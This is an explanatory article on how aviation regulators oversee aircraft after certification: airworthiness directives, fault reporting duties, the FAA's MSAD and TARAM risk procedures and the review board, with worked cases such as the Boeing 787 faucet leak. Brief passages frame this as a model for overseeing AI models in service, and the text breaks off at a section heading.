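# Continued operational safety and airworthiness directives in civil aviation, and what they offer for AI models in service

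## How is an aircraft overseen after it has been certified?

Continued operational safety is the oversight of an aircraft design after the aircraft has entered service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses this term; the international term is continuing airworthiness. Regulators collect reports of faults, judge the danger that each fault poses to all aircraft of the same design, and order a correction if they find the danger unacceptable. The order, called an airworthiness directive (AD), is legally binding and can require operators to inspect, change, limit or ground every affected aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance. The FAA issues directives for the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues them for the EU and the non-EU states that take part in its work.

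### What certification approves, and what it misses

A type certificate is the regulator's approval of an aircraft design. It covers the drawings and specifications, the materials and manufacturing processes, the operating limits, and the limits on how long certain parts may stay in use. Hundreds or thousands of identical aircraft may fly under one certificate. In the United States, part 21 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR part 21) sets out the certification procedure, and an airliner must also meet the design standards of part 25. *Aircraft Certification* (Sovero, 2026) divides the process into up to eight phases.

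Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate. The FAA issues it when the aircraft matches the approved design and is in a condition for safe flight, and it stays valid only while the owner keeps up the required maintenance. Unlike a botched repair, which makes one airplane unsafe, a design flaw is present in every airplane of the type, including those that match the approved design and are properly maintained.

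Certification cannot catch every flaw of that sort, and the plainest reason is that test aircraft fly too few hours. Under 14 CFR 21.35, an aircraft with a new type of turbine engine must fly at least 300 hours to show that it works reliably; for most others the minimum is 150. A fault that occurs on average once in 100,000 flight hours has about a 0.3 percent chance of appearing at least once in 300 hours (1 − e^(−300/100,000)), and about a 5 percent chance in a test program of 5,000 hours. If airlines then fly 150 long-haul airplanes for 4,000 hours each in the first year, they will fly 600,000 hours in total and should expect the fault six times.

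Part 25 also requires a level of safety too high to demonstrate by flying. A failure that would destroy the airplane must be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance puts at around one in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers therefore rely on analysis, combining the failure rates of parts with assumptions about how pilots will react and how well mechanics will work. Some of those assumptions turn out wrong. *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (2023), the FAA's procedure for handling in-service faults, now requires an engineer who analyzes a fault in flight controls to pass data on pilots' responses to the offices that certify designs, so that they can test the original assumptions and correct them. The FAA revised the procedure partly to carry out a 2020 law that Congress passed after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

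Aircraft also deteriorate with age. Metal fatigues, seals harden, and bonded parts separate, often after many more years than any test airplane has flown. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that had made almost 90,000 flights lost a large section of its upper fuselage in the air because small fatigue cracks had joined up.

### Who does what

The company that holds the approval for a design, called the design approval holder, has the heaviest duties. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, the holder of a type certificate must notify the agency of failures, malfunctions and defects in its products, develop design changes that correct an unsafe condition, and build the correction into new production. An unsafe condition is a fault that the regulator has found dangerous enough to make correction mandatory. Manufacturers also write service bulletins, which are instructions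 for an inspection or repair and are mandatory only if a directive or another rule requires them. Besides the big airframe makers, design approval holders include companies that hold the approval for a modification or a single article, and the same faulty part from one of these companies may turn up in several aircraft types.

The operator, meaning the airline or owner that flies the aircraft, must carry out every directive that applies to the aircraft. Anyone who flies an aircraft that does not comply breaks the law, even if the manufacturer caused the fault. Repair stations, which are FAA-approved maintenance workshops, do much of the physical work. They and the airlines must also file service difficulty reports with the FAA on the failures and defects they find, within set deadlines.

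Two divisions of the FAA's Aircraft Certification Service oversee certified aircraft. The Integrated Certificate Management Division (AIR-500) oversees large airplanes in commercial operation and their engines. The Compliance and Airworthiness Division (AIR-700) covers small airplanes, helicopters, business jets, and their engines and propellers. AIR-500, the newer division, dates from the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service 2023 Reorganization* (2023), which also merged twelve certification offices into three branches. In January 2026 the FAA (2026) announced what it called the largest overhaul in its history. This renamed the parent organization the Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Organization and moved safety management, previously spread across five parts of the agency, into one new office. Both divisions remain on the organization chart of the FAA (2026), last edited on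 October 4, each with its own operational safety branch (AIR-520 and AIR-720).

EASA does the corresponding work in Europe. According to SKYbrary's *Airworthiness Directive*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, EASA issues its own directives and, for imported aircraft, normally endorses those of the country that oversees the design. The national authority in the country where an aircraft is registered passes the directives on to its owner.

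Accident investigators are independent of the regulator. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of an accident and sends safety recommendations to the FAA, which must respond but may decline them. The NTSB cannot ground an airplane or order a repair, so a sound recommendation can go unadopted for years. But because the investigators did not approve the design, they have no earlier decision to defend and can criticize the regulator as freely as the manufacturer.

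These powers and duties rest on a handful of texts.

| Text | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Annex 8 to the Chicago Convention, from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency | International airworthiness standards, and the duty of countries to send each other mandatory safety information, usually in the form of directives |
| 49 U.S.C. 44701 | The act of Congress that charges the FAA with promoting safe flight by regulation, and the authority it cites in its directives |
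| 14 CFR part 21 | US rules on type certificates, including the holder's duties to report defects and develop corrections |
| 14 CFR part 39 | The legal force of US directives, and the ban on operating a product that does not comply |
| Regulation (EU) 748/2012, Annex I (Part 21) | The European counterpart to the US part 21, with the criteria on which EASA issues a directive |

### One fault, from report to repair

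A leaking faucet on the Boeing 787 shows the whole cycle. The FAA received reports that water was leaking from the faucet control module, which mixes the water for a lavatory washbasin, and that nobody on board had noticed. In flight, the water ran under the passenger floor and into the electronics bays. Boeing wrote inspection instructions dated November 2022, eleven years after airlines began carrying passengers on the 787.

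For any such report, the FAA's engineers follow the fifteen-step Monitor Safety/Analyze Data procedure (MSAD). Once they have collected the data, a senior engineer, or preferably a group from several disciplines, triages it using a list of questions. These cover whether the fault needs immediate action, whether electronic tampering with the aircraft's systems could have caused it, whether an existing directive already deals with it, and whether it might affect other products. If the risk is negligible, the engineers do not pursue it further, but they keep the record because a run of trivial events may later add up to a trend.

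The faucet fault was handled through the ordinary, slower process, but a fault in the same model's cockpit seats went through the fast one. In March 2024 a captain's seat moved forward on its own and pushed him into the control column, which disconnected the autopilot and sent the airplane into a rapid descent until the first officer took over. AJOT's *FAA orders 787 cockpit seat checks after rise in incidents*, a trade-press report, says that Latam Airlines operated the flight and that dozens of people were injured. Boeing warned operators that month, but its notice was not binding. Four more reports of moving seats followed, the last in June. On August 21 the FAA (2024) issued a rule with immediate effect, without asking for comments first. Operators of an estimated 158 US airplanes had 30 days to check the seat switches for cracked or loose caps, which takes about an hour of labor per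 airplane. Two of the five incidents were still under investigation, but the FAA had enough information to act. Its procedure allows engineers in an urgent case to start the directive and complete the full risk analysis afterward.

Ordinarily, the analysis comes first. The engineer lists what the fault could lead to, estimates how probable and how severe each outcome is, and multiplies these by the amount of flying the affected fleet has left. In the faucet example, an unnoticed leak could wet electronic units, several units could then fail at once, and the airplane could become unable to continue to a safe landing. Each step has its own probability, and the leak is a safety matter only because it could lead to the last one. The engineer also calculates the risk to a single aircraft or person, because a small fleet can have a low total risk even when each flight is too dangerous.

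These figures go to the Corrective Action Review Board (CARB), the FAA panel that decides whether the condition is unsafe and what to do about it. The board compares them with the FAA's risk guidelines for that kind of aircraft. It can recommend a causal analysis, which engineers must do anyway if the cause is unclear or an earlier fix has failed. If the cause is a flaw in the product, the FAA moves toward a directive or an advisory bulletin. If the manufacturer's own processes are to blame, it refers the matter to the officials who oversee the manufacturer's certificates. Problems in maintenance or air traffic control go to another part of the FAA.

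For the faucet, the board's finding led to two directives. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2023) proposed the first in April 2023 and asked for comments. The FAA (2024) then adopted a rule, in force from March 7, 2024, that required operators to look under every washbasin at set intervals and replace any module that leaked. These measures made flying safer but did not remove the fault. Investigators had meanwhile traced the leaks to a rubber O-ring at the top of the mixing chamber, and Boeing designed a module that does not leak there. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) proposed making the new module compulsory.

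Most comments on that proposal came from people who had to do the work. Jetstar, an Australian airline, had already started and pointed out that Boeing's instructions told mechanics to put back fasteners that cannot be reused. Boeing, Jetstar and the Japanese airline All Nippon Airways also found wrong location numbers in the drawings. The FAA included corrections for these errors in the final rule, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026), which took effect on March 9, 2026. Otherwise the mistakes would have become legally binding, because a directive makes the manufacturer's instructions mandatory.

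Operators are then responsible for complying. Fitting the new module costs about $6,300 per airplane and allows an airline to stop the repeated inspections, which cost about $170 per airplane each time. Including other one-time work on some or all of the airplanes, the FAA's estimates for the US fleet total roughly $1.4 million, though Boeing may cover part of this under warranty. An airline that wants to do the repair differently can ask the FAA to approve another method. The directive lists more than a thousand airplanes by production number, but the FAA counts only 155 of them on the US register, and the rest fly under other countries' authority.

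FAA staff monitor whether the risk falls as operators install the fix, and new reports go into the same data that started the process. More than three years passed between Boeing's first instructions on the faucet and a compulsory permanent repair, which is a long time for a fault that the FAA thought could end in the loss of an airplane. The delay is defensible if the inspections caught leaks early enough, but outsiders cannot easily check this because the FAA published its conclusion about the faucet without the risk figures behind it.

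### AI models in service

A frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, is in service once people outside the company that trained it (the developer) can use it. The developer may run the model on its own servers and give users access over the internet, in which case it can change or withdraw the model for everyone within hours. Another company, a deployer, may build the model into its own product, where faults can appear that the developer never sees. The developer may also release the model's parameters for anyone to download and run, and no one can recall such an open-weight model.

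People looking for an example to follow in overseeing AI turn to aviation because it starts with a similar problem. Many users depend on one design and share its flaws, and testing before release covers only a small part of what they will do with it. Aviation has worked out who must report a fault, who decides whether it is dangerous, and who must fix it by when. Its directives already apply to software. In February 2026 the FAA ordered operators of two Embraer jet models to adopt a new version of their computerized flight manual because the part that calculates takeoffs contained an inconsistency.

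## How do regulators learn of faults in service?

Regulators rarely discover faults in service themselves. A mechanic finds a crack, a pilot shuts down an engine, or a manufacturer notices that airlines keep sending back the same part. The FAA or EASA then hears about it because the law requires a company to report it, or because someone chooses to. Mandatory reports in the United States mostly concern broken hardware. Voluntary reports also cover mistakes and near misses, which people will admit to only if they expect to keep their jobs and licenses.

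### What companies must report

US law places separate reporting duties on the company that holds the design approval, the airline and the repair station. The European Union has one rule for design approval holders and a broader regulation that covers most people who work in aviation.

| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 CFR 21.3 (US) | Holders of type certificates and of approvals for modifications and parts | A fault that the holder determines has led to one of 13 listed events, or a defect in a released product that could lead to one | 24 hours after the holder determines that a reportable fault has occurred |
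| 14 CFR 121.703 (US) | Airlines | 17 listed kinds of fault, and any other fault that in the airline's opinion has endangered or may endanger an aircraft | 96 hours after the end of the reporting day |
| 14 CFR 135.415 (US) | Charter and commuter operators | 16 listed kinds of fault, and the same general clause | 96 hours after the end of the reporting day |
| 14 CFR 145.221 (US) | Repair stations | Any serious failure, malfunction or defect | 96 hours after discovery |
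| Part 21, point 21.A.3A (EU) | Design approval holders | A fault that has caused or may cause an unsafe condition | 72 hours after the holder identifies the possible unsafe condition |
| Regulation (EU) 376/2014 | Pilots, maintenance staff, air traffic controllers and other listed groups, then their employers | Events on lists that the European Commission publishes | 72 hours for the individual, then 72 hours for the employer |

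Manufacturers' 24-hour reporting deadline, apparently the strictest, runs only from when the company has determined that a reportable fault occurred, according to the text of 21.3 reprinted for training by ARSA (2023), a trade association of repair stations. The company's engineers can therefore study a puzzling fault for weeks before the 24 hours begin. The company also makes the first judgment on whether a fault is dangerous, and that judgment may be questioned many years later, as happened with Boeing's assurance to MD-11 operators in 2011 that broken bearings in an engine mount would not endanger flight.

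The FAA's *Aviation Safety (AVS) Service Difficulty Reporting System* (2024), an order to the agency's own staff, gives examples of the 13 events, including fires, toxic gases, leaks of flammable fluid, brake failures and malfunctions of the flight controls. A manufacturer must report a defect that could cause one of these events even if nothing has happened yet, unless it catches the defect before the product leaves its quality system. It need not report a fault that someone else has already reported to the FAA, or one caused by improper maintenance or use. The maintenance exception is delicate because the manufacturer itself decides whether maintenance or design caused the fault.

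When airliners are approved for routes far from any suitable airport, their makers and the engine makers must send the FAA monthly data on the reliability of those airplanes and engines worldwide. They must also investigate every in-flight engine shutdown that their own design caused.

Airlines must report the problems listed in 14 CFR 121.703, part of *Records and Reports* in the eCFR, the online edition of the US federal regulations. These include fires and false fire warnings, engine shutdowns in flight, fumes in the cabin, landing gear that moves without a command, and cracks or corrosion beyond the accepted limits. Airlines must also report emergency exits and slides that fail, even in training. The list for charter operators, in the eCFR's *Service difficulty reports*, is nearly identical but omits the evacuation equipment.

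The general clause about endangering an aircraft is older than the list. The FAA's forerunner, the Civil Aeronautics Administration, originally required operators to report any fault that endangered or could have endangered an aircraft. After complaints that this was too vague, it added specific events and kept the original wording. The general clause still matters for faults that look harmless. A leaking faucet on a Boeing 787 is not among the 17 listed items, so an airline would have to report it only once it formed the opinion that the water might endanger the airplane.

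In practice, airlines also have more than 96 hours to report a fault. Their reporting day runs from 9 a.m. to 9 a.m., the 96 hours begin when it ends, and a report due on a weekend can wait until Monday. A fault found at 9:30 on a Monday morning can lawfully reach the FAA a week later. If an airplane is out of service for more than 72 hours, the FAA counts the 96 hours from the paperwork that returns it to service. Mechanics open up much of the hidden structure during heavy maintenance checks, which can last for weeks. A serious crack found on the second day of such a check may not appear in the FAA's database until the airplane flies again, and other airplanes with the same crack may be flying meanwhile.

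Requiring more reports would not necessarily help. In August 2014 the FAA deleted the word "serious" from its reporting rule for repair stations, believing it was correcting an earlier oversight. Read literally, the new text required repair stations to report every failed part that arrived for repair, which is most of what they handle. According to the Aircraft Electronics Association's *Service Difficulty Reports*, a coalition of trade groups petitioned against the change, and the FAA published a correction saying it had never meant to require this. In its staff order, the FAA now tells repair stations to look for faults with an unusual or unknown cause, or a cause in the design or production, and to report those that would endanger flight.

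European rules require more analysis after the first report. Under Regulation 376/2014, an employer that identifies an actual or potential safety risk must send the authority the preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days of the original notification. Final results should in principle follow within three months. US airlines must send additional information "expeditiously", with no fixed date, and a manufacturer must hand over the results of its investigation if the FAA asks for them. The FAA can also require the manufacturer to supply the data needed to write a directive. Europe's deadlines help a regulator see when a company has stopped looking for a cause, though a company can still meet them with a poor analysis.

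### Why people report their own mistakes

A mechanic who installs a part backward, or a pilot who misreads a display and recovers in time, may be the only person who knows about the error. Both may have broken a rule, so the FAA offers them some protection in return for reporting it.

Airline employees can report safety problems through the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which an airline sets up by agreement with the FAA and usually a union. A committee with one member from each party reviews the reports and decides by consensus whether to accept them. If it accepts a report, the FAA generally seeks no penalty for a violation that it learned of only from that report. The committee rejects reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety. The protection therefore covers honest errors, including some for which the FAA would otherwise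 suspend a pilot's license.

Under a Flight Operational Quality Assurance program, an airline also downloads the data its aircraft record on ordinary flights and searches them for events such as hard landings or approaches flown too fast. The FAA sees the data in aggregate, without the names of crews. Under 14 CFR 13.401, it may not use data from an approved program to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The recordings show events that crews forgot or never noticed, but not why a pilot did something.

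Pilots, mechanics, cabin crew and controllers can also report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is run by NASA, an agency with no power to punish anyone in aviation. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before they put a report in the database. If the FAA learns of a reported violation by another route, it may still record the violation, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the reporter had no FAA violation in the previous five years, and the report went to NASA within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or cases that reveal a lack of competence.

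Because the reports are anonymous, engineers cannot call the pilot back or, in most cases, find the airplane. The reports can reveal a hazard, but they are much less useful for calculating how often it occurs, because people choose whether to write, and publicity about a problem prompts more of them to do so.

European Union Regulation 376/2014 protects staff who report safety problems. Employers may not penalize staff because of a report. Subject to national criminal law, member states may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach that they learned of only through a report. The protection does not cover willful misconduct, or a serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional care. It applies to mandatory reports as well as voluntary ones, which matters because individual mechanics and pilots have a legal duty to report.

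Much of this information goes into the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS), which the FAA and the industry launched in 2007. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), an expert review of the FAA's risk calculations for large airplanes, counted 104 data sources in it. These include public accident records and service difficulty reports, as well as confidential flight recorder data from airlines and voluntary reports from their crews. The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, operates the system for the FAA. Keeping confidential data with an outside body reassures the airlines, but FAA engineers have to submit a request when they have a question.

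### Safety management inside the companies

Regulators increasingly want companies to find hazards before there is anything to report. A safety management system is a set of procedures by which a company identifies hazards, assesses the risk, decides on controls and checks whether the controls work. The company also names an executive accountable for safety. The US requirements are in 14 CFR part 5.

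When the FAA issued its service difficulty order in March 2024, part 5 applied only to airlines. In April the agency extended the rule to charter and commuter operators, to certain air tour operators, and to companies that hold both the type certificate and the production certificate for the same product. Congress had ordered the extension to manufacturers in the 2020 law that followed the 737 MAX crashes. Companies that already held both certificates when the extension took effect have until May 28, 2027 to put their safety management systems in place. The rule does not cover companies that make only replacement parts.

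One new provision requires a company that identifies a hazard to tell any company it works with that could reduce the risk, so an airline that finds a design problem must inform the manufacturer even if no reporting rule lists the event. Another requires manufacturers to run a confidential reporting system for employees and send the FAA a summary of the reports every six months. An assembly worker's concern can therefore reach the regulator in some form even if it does not qualify as a reportable defect.

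How much this adds will depend on the companies, since they write the summaries and analyze their own hazards. The FAA already encourages voluntary agreements under which a manufacturer carries out many steps of the MSAD procedure on its own products while FAA engineers oversee the work. The manufacturer knows the design best and has the most data, but it also has the most to lose from a finding that the design is unsafe.

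### From the hangar to an FAA engineer

Suppose mechanics at a repair station find a crack in a fuselage fitting during a heavy check, and the crack is longer than the manufacturer allows. The airline must report it, though the repair station may file the report on the airline's behalf if it sends the airline a copy. Whoever files it enters the aircraft's type and registration, the part, the time since the part's last overhaul, the apparent cause and the repair into an online FAA database. The report must be filed even if some of these details are missing.

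The inspector responsible for an airline is normally the first person at the FAA to read its reports. Companies can enter reports directly into the database without going through the inspector's office, so the agency instructs inspectors to look for them there. Inspectors receive email alerts only if they have asked for them. The inspector checks that the report is complete and that the repair was acceptable. If an airline's reports are persistently inaccurate, the inspector should also examine its reporting procedures.

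Someone must then ask whether the crack affects other airplanes of the same design. The FAA's instructions on this point are oddly loose. One paragraph of the order only encourages inspectors to consult colleagues about an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other products, while a later one requires them to pass such conditions to the certification engineers. In case the inspector does nothing, specialists in particular aircraft types in the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Division also monitor the database and act as a link between the airline inspectors and the engineers.

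Engineers begin MSAD by acquiring data. The FAA lists more than two dozen possible sources and does not expect anyone to use all of them. For the cracked fitting, an engineer might compare manufacturers' reports with service difficulty reports from other airlines, and look through the monthly summaries of flights interrupted by mechanical trouble. Inspectors' findings can show whether an earlier fix has reached the fleet. The FAA also points engineers to the Aviation Herald, a website that publishes news of accidents and incidents, and, for small private aircraft, to sales listings, which give the hours an airframe has flown.

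The second step is triage, in which each yes to a question commits the engineers to a particular action. If the danger is urgent, they call an emergency meeting of the Corrective Action Review Board and brief management. If the report may contain sensitive security information or evidence of electronic tampering, they must call in specialists, who can move the case out of the ordinary process. If a design fault may affect several products, they refer it to the section that coordinates fleet safety across them. If an existing directive already deals with the hazard adequately, they link the new report to it. This link is useful because a run of new reports under an old directive may mean that the fix is not working.

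Engineers can answer yes to more than one question, and may return to the questions when new information arrives. A potential hazard that needs more investigation goes to an assigned engineer, who calculates the risk. The FAA keeps a record of cases that the engineers set aside as negligible, so it can reopen them.

Retaining reports matters because a single airline may not see enough cases to notice a pattern. If 20 airlines each find the same cracked fitting once every two years, each will probably treat it as an isolated repair, but the FAA will receive ten reports a year. Its staff must be able to tell that the ten reports concern the same fault. According to the National Academies, MSAD sorts data by a standard set of categories for this reason. Staff can still miss a match if a report describes the part or the cause vaguely.

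### Where reports are late, thin or missing

The FAA has acknowledged that it handled the reports badly for years. In July 2011 it canceled the order that had governed service difficulty reporting since 1978, and did not replace it until March 2024. Staff carried on largely from habit, but after a reorganization abolished the regional offices, management of the data became, in the agency's words, "very inconsistent". In the 1940s, by contrast, one office in Washington received the reports, circulated them to the industry and followed each hazardous fault until it was permanently corrected. That would be hard to do by hand with today's volume, but it made one group responsible for the outcome.

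The FAA has also struggled to improve the reporting rules. It published an extensive rewrite in September 2000, postponed it, and then withdrew it in *Service Difficulty Reports* (2005) to re-examine the program. The same document extended the airlines' deadline from 72 to 96 hours. The FAA could then receive warnings up to a day later, but airlines had longer to gather the facts, so their reports were fuller and needed fewer follow-ups.

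Many of the reports probably still contain little detail. In *Service Difficulty Report; Agency Information Collection Activities* (2024), a notice about the paperwork burden, the FAA estimated about 60,000 respondents and 15 minutes per response. That is enough time to identify a part and describe the damage, but rarely enough to establish a cause. The FAA nevertheless describes these reports as the basis for airworthiness directives. Owners of private aircraft mostly have no duty to report, so the data on small airplanes depend on voluntary reports.

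Access to ASIAS data is slow and limited. The National Academies, drawing in part on a 2021 audit by the Transportation Department's Inspector General, found that some requests for data took months to fill and that the FAA had no robust way of deciding which to handle first. Airline inspectors received some information from the system but could not see national trends that would have helped them judge the airline they oversaw. The FAA said that by June 30, 2022, it would introduce criteria for ranking requests, and it did not expect full predictive capabilities before 2025. These delays may matter little for an urgent fault, because engineers can act on a handful of reports. They do more to hinder the search for faults that nobody has yet recognized, which was the main reason for pooling the data.

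ASIAS also contains no worldwide operational data, which is a large gap because the FAA oversees designs, such as the 787, that are flown mostly by foreign airlines. For 787s on foreign registers, the FAA depends heavily on Boeing, which must report under 21.3 on its products wherever they fly. Foreign authorities also send the FAA information. The National Academies found that when FAA engineers want more detail than the rules require, the manufacturer can decide whether to share its underlying data.

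Nobody can say with confidence what share of faults goes unreported. An airline that files many reports may have a badly maintained fleet or just conscientious staff, and it is hard to tell which from the count alone. Underreporting also affects risk calculations, because engineers often estimate a fault's frequency by dividing the known cases by the hours flown. If airlines report only half the cases, the estimated frequency and the calculated risk will both be half their true values.

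## How do regulators decide that a fault is unsafe, and how long aircraft may fly with it?

When a reported fault looks dangerous, FAA engineers estimate how many fatal accidents it would cause if nobody fixed it. If the figure is too high, a board of FAA specialists normally finds the condition unsafe. The engineers then estimate how many deaths to expect while airlines are still installing the repair, and that figure limits how long the aircraft may fly with the fault.

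For airliners and business jets, the engineers use the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which the FAA introduced in November 2011. Before that, they relied mostly on engineering judgment and had a formal method only for engines, according to the FAA's draft policy statement *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*. The FAA still uses that older method for engines, published as advisory circular AC 39-8, and based its methods for helicopters and small airplanes on the same circular.

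### When the calculation can wait

In an urgent case, engineers can start the directive before they finish the full risk analysis. The third step of the FAA's MSAD procedure still requires them to do whatever analysis they can first and to get the agreement of management or the Corrective Action Review Board. They must complete the full analysis afterward, because emergency orders often rely on a hurried measure such as an inspection, and engineers need the risk figures to tell how soon a permanent repair must follow.

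If the FAA expects to issue a directive after a fatal accident involving a passenger airliner with 30 or more seats, it must also send the findings to Congress. Congress added this requirement in the 2020 law after learning of a risk calculation the FAA made between the two 737 MAX crashes.

The FAA has already decided that a few kinds of fault require a directive, whatever the calculated risk. These include some fatigue problems in aging airplanes, fuel-tank ignition hazards and new life limits for critical parts. Engineers may skip the risk calculation in these cases but must still take the fault and the proposed remedy to the board.

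### From a fault rate to expected deaths

The basic formula has three terms:

fleet risk = expected occurrences × conditional probability of an unsafe outcome × severity

The expected number of occurrences is the fault's rate per flight hour multiplied by the hours the affected aircraft will fly before they retire. Engineers normally count the worldwide fleet. A draft revision of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, which keeps the basic formulas of 2011, also includes aircraft not yet built if the manufacturer has no plan to correct the fault in production. Without better data, engineers assume that an airplane will retire at 35 years.

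Engineers usually estimate a fault's rate by dividing the number of known cases by the hours flown. If the fault has never occurred in service, they can divide 0.693 by the hours instead, which gives the rate at which there would have been an even chance of seeing no cases so far. Ten million hours without a case would give a rate of about seven per 100 million hours, or 7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

The conditional probability is the chance that the fault, once it occurs, ends in a particular disaster such as an uncontrolled crash. Engineers calculate it by multiplying the probabilities of each step from the fault to the disaster. In an example in the draft handbook, a capacitor short-circuits in the control box of a cabin entertainment system. One of nine such failures had burned through the box. The engineer judges that one burn-through in 20 would start an uncontrolled fire, and that nine in ten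 of those fires would bring the airplane down. Multiplying these figures gives 0.005, or one crash for every 200 short circuits.

Severity is the fatal injury ratio, the share of people aboard expected to die in an accident of that kind. The FAA derives it from past accidents, including those in which nobody died. In the handbook's examples, the ratio is 0.68 for an uncontrolled crash and 1.0 for a breakup in flight. The National Academies noted that the FAA sometimes used ratios above one because it also counted deaths on the ground.

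The 2011 handbook expresses severity in two ways. To decide whether a fault is unsafe, engineers count weighted events, where an accident that kills everyone aboard counts as 1 and an accident that kills 40 percent counts as 0.4. To decide how long the repair may take, they multiply the weighted events by the number of people aboard to get expected deaths.

Engineers also calculate individual risk, the chance per flight hour that the fault will kill a given person aboard. They multiply the fault rate by the conditional probability and the fatal injury ratio, without counting aircraft or hours. The FAA then compares the results with these guidelines from 2011:

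| Measure | Unit | Guideline | If the estimate is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total uncorrected fleet risk | Weighted events over the fleet's remaining life, without a mandatory fix | 0.02 | The fault is probably an unsafe condition |
| Uncorrected individual risk | Chance of death per person per flight hour | 10⁻⁷ | The fault is probably an unsafe condition |
| Control-program fleet risk | Expected deaths across the fleet until the fix is in place | 3 | The repair schedule is too slow |
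| Control-program individual risk | Chance of death per person per flight hour until the fix is in place | 10⁻⁶ | The FAA should consider urgent action |
| Control-program individual risk | Same | 10⁻⁵ | The aircraft is not airworthy |

The fleet guideline of 0.02 corresponds to a one-in-50 chance that the fault will kill everyone aboard one airplane before the fleet retires. At the individual guideline of 10⁻⁷, a passenger on a ten-hour flight has a one-in-a-million chance of dying because of the fault. Each guideline applies to a single fault, so an aircraft type with several uncorrected faults can carry several times as much risk.

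Suppose each of 500 aircraft carries 150 people, flies 3,000 hours a year and has 20 years of service left. A part fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, one failure in 20 leads to an accident, and each accident kills 40 percent of those aboard. The manufacturer and the airlines need 18 months to fix the part.

| Quantity | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected occurrences | 500 × 3,000 × 20 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 |
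| Expected accidents | 3 × 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Total uncorrected fleet risk | 0.15 × 0.4 | 0.06 weighted events |
| Uncorrected individual risk | 10⁻⁷ × 0.05 × 0.4 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour |
| Control-program fleet risk over 18 months | 500 × 3,000 × 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.05 × 0.4 × 150 | 0.675 expected deaths |
| Time until the limit of 3 deaths | 3 ÷ 0.45 deaths a year | about 6.7 years |

Action is warranted because fleet risk is three times the guideline, even though the risk to any one passenger is only a fiftieth of the individual guideline. The 18-month program is well within its limit. The expected 0.675 deaths reflect about a 1-in-90 chance of an accident during the program, with an average of 60 deaths if one occurs.

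Small fleets can have the opposite problem. If ten aircraft have 50,000 flight hours left between them and an individual risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, their total fleet risk is 0.01, half the guideline. Yet everyone who boards one takes twice the individual risk the FAA considers acceptable.

The calculation is different for faults that develop with age, such as fatigue cracks, which become more likely the more an airplane flies. Engineers fit a Weibull distribution, a curve whose shape parameter, β, sets how the failure rate changes with age. If β is 1, the rate is constant. For cracks in aluminum structure, the FAA recommends a β of 4, which makes the failure rate eight times as high when an airplane's age doubles. Engineers calculate each airplane's chance of failing before it retires, given that it has survived so far. They add up these chances and multiply the total by the chance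 that nobody will find the crack in time.

The draft handbook applies this to an imaginary fleet of 53 old freighters with cracks in the wing. The engineers expect 3.2 of the aircraft to develop a crack that would break the wing if nobody found it. They put the chance of missing such a crack at 1 in 20, because fuel leaks revealed all three cracks found so far. The fleet risk is therefore 0.16 weighted events, eight times the guideline. The FAA tells engineers to check a calculation like this by running it on the fleet's past. If it predicts several accidents and none has happened, the assumptions are too pessimistic.

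TARAM's guidelines cover only deaths. If a fault may injure people without killing them, the manager of the certification branch responsible for the airplane decides case by case whether the risk justifies action.

### The Corrective Action Review Board

The board must consider any fault whose estimated risk is more than two-thirds of a guideline. These thresholds are about 0.013 weighted events for fleet risk and 7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for individual risk. If both estimates are below their thresholds, the engineer can close the case but must record the reasons.

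This margin allows for only a little error. If a fault has a true fleet risk of 0.025 but airlines report only half the cases, engineers will estimate the risk at 0.0125, and the fault need not go to the board even though its true risk exceeds the guideline. But engineers must take any proposed directive to the board whatever the risk, and according to the FAA they can raise a fault without a manager's approval if a senior colleague supports them.

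The board's required members are all FAA staff. The certification branch manager and a technical adviser on operational safety chair it together, and a program manager runs the meeting and makes sure someone takes minutes. The engineer assigned to the fault presents the case. At least three other engineers attend, one with experience of the hazard and two from other disciplines. The branch must also bring in people from flight testing, production oversight and the Aircraft Evaluation Division. If the National Transportation Safety Board is involved, the liaison to the FAA's own accident investigation office must attend too.

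The board can accept the engineer's recommendation, choose another course or postpone the decision to get more information. Members try to reach consensus, and if they cannot, the branch manager decides. The board uses the guidelines but is not bound by them. In rare cases, the engineer or FAA management may recommend something that the figures do not support, and the board records whether it agreed. The FAA does not allow factors unrelated to the risk in the calculation itself, so an engineer may not lower a risk figure because the repair is expensive.

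The branch manager must sign a memo affirming the decision and accepting the risk if a fault is to be left uncorrected when its risk is above the guideline. The memo goes into the minutes, so investigators can later find out who accepted the risk. But the same manager chooses the branch's representatives on the board, co-chairs it and settles its disagreements. The main protection against a manager's mistake is that other specialists at the meeting will object and the minutes will record their objections.

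Only the head of the FAA, the Administrator, can ground an aircraft type. The FAA has no numerical threshold for doing so, and a National Academies committee thought it should not have one. But the committee wanted the Administrator and senior staff to see and understand the TARAM results for any serious fault.

### From the cause to a repair

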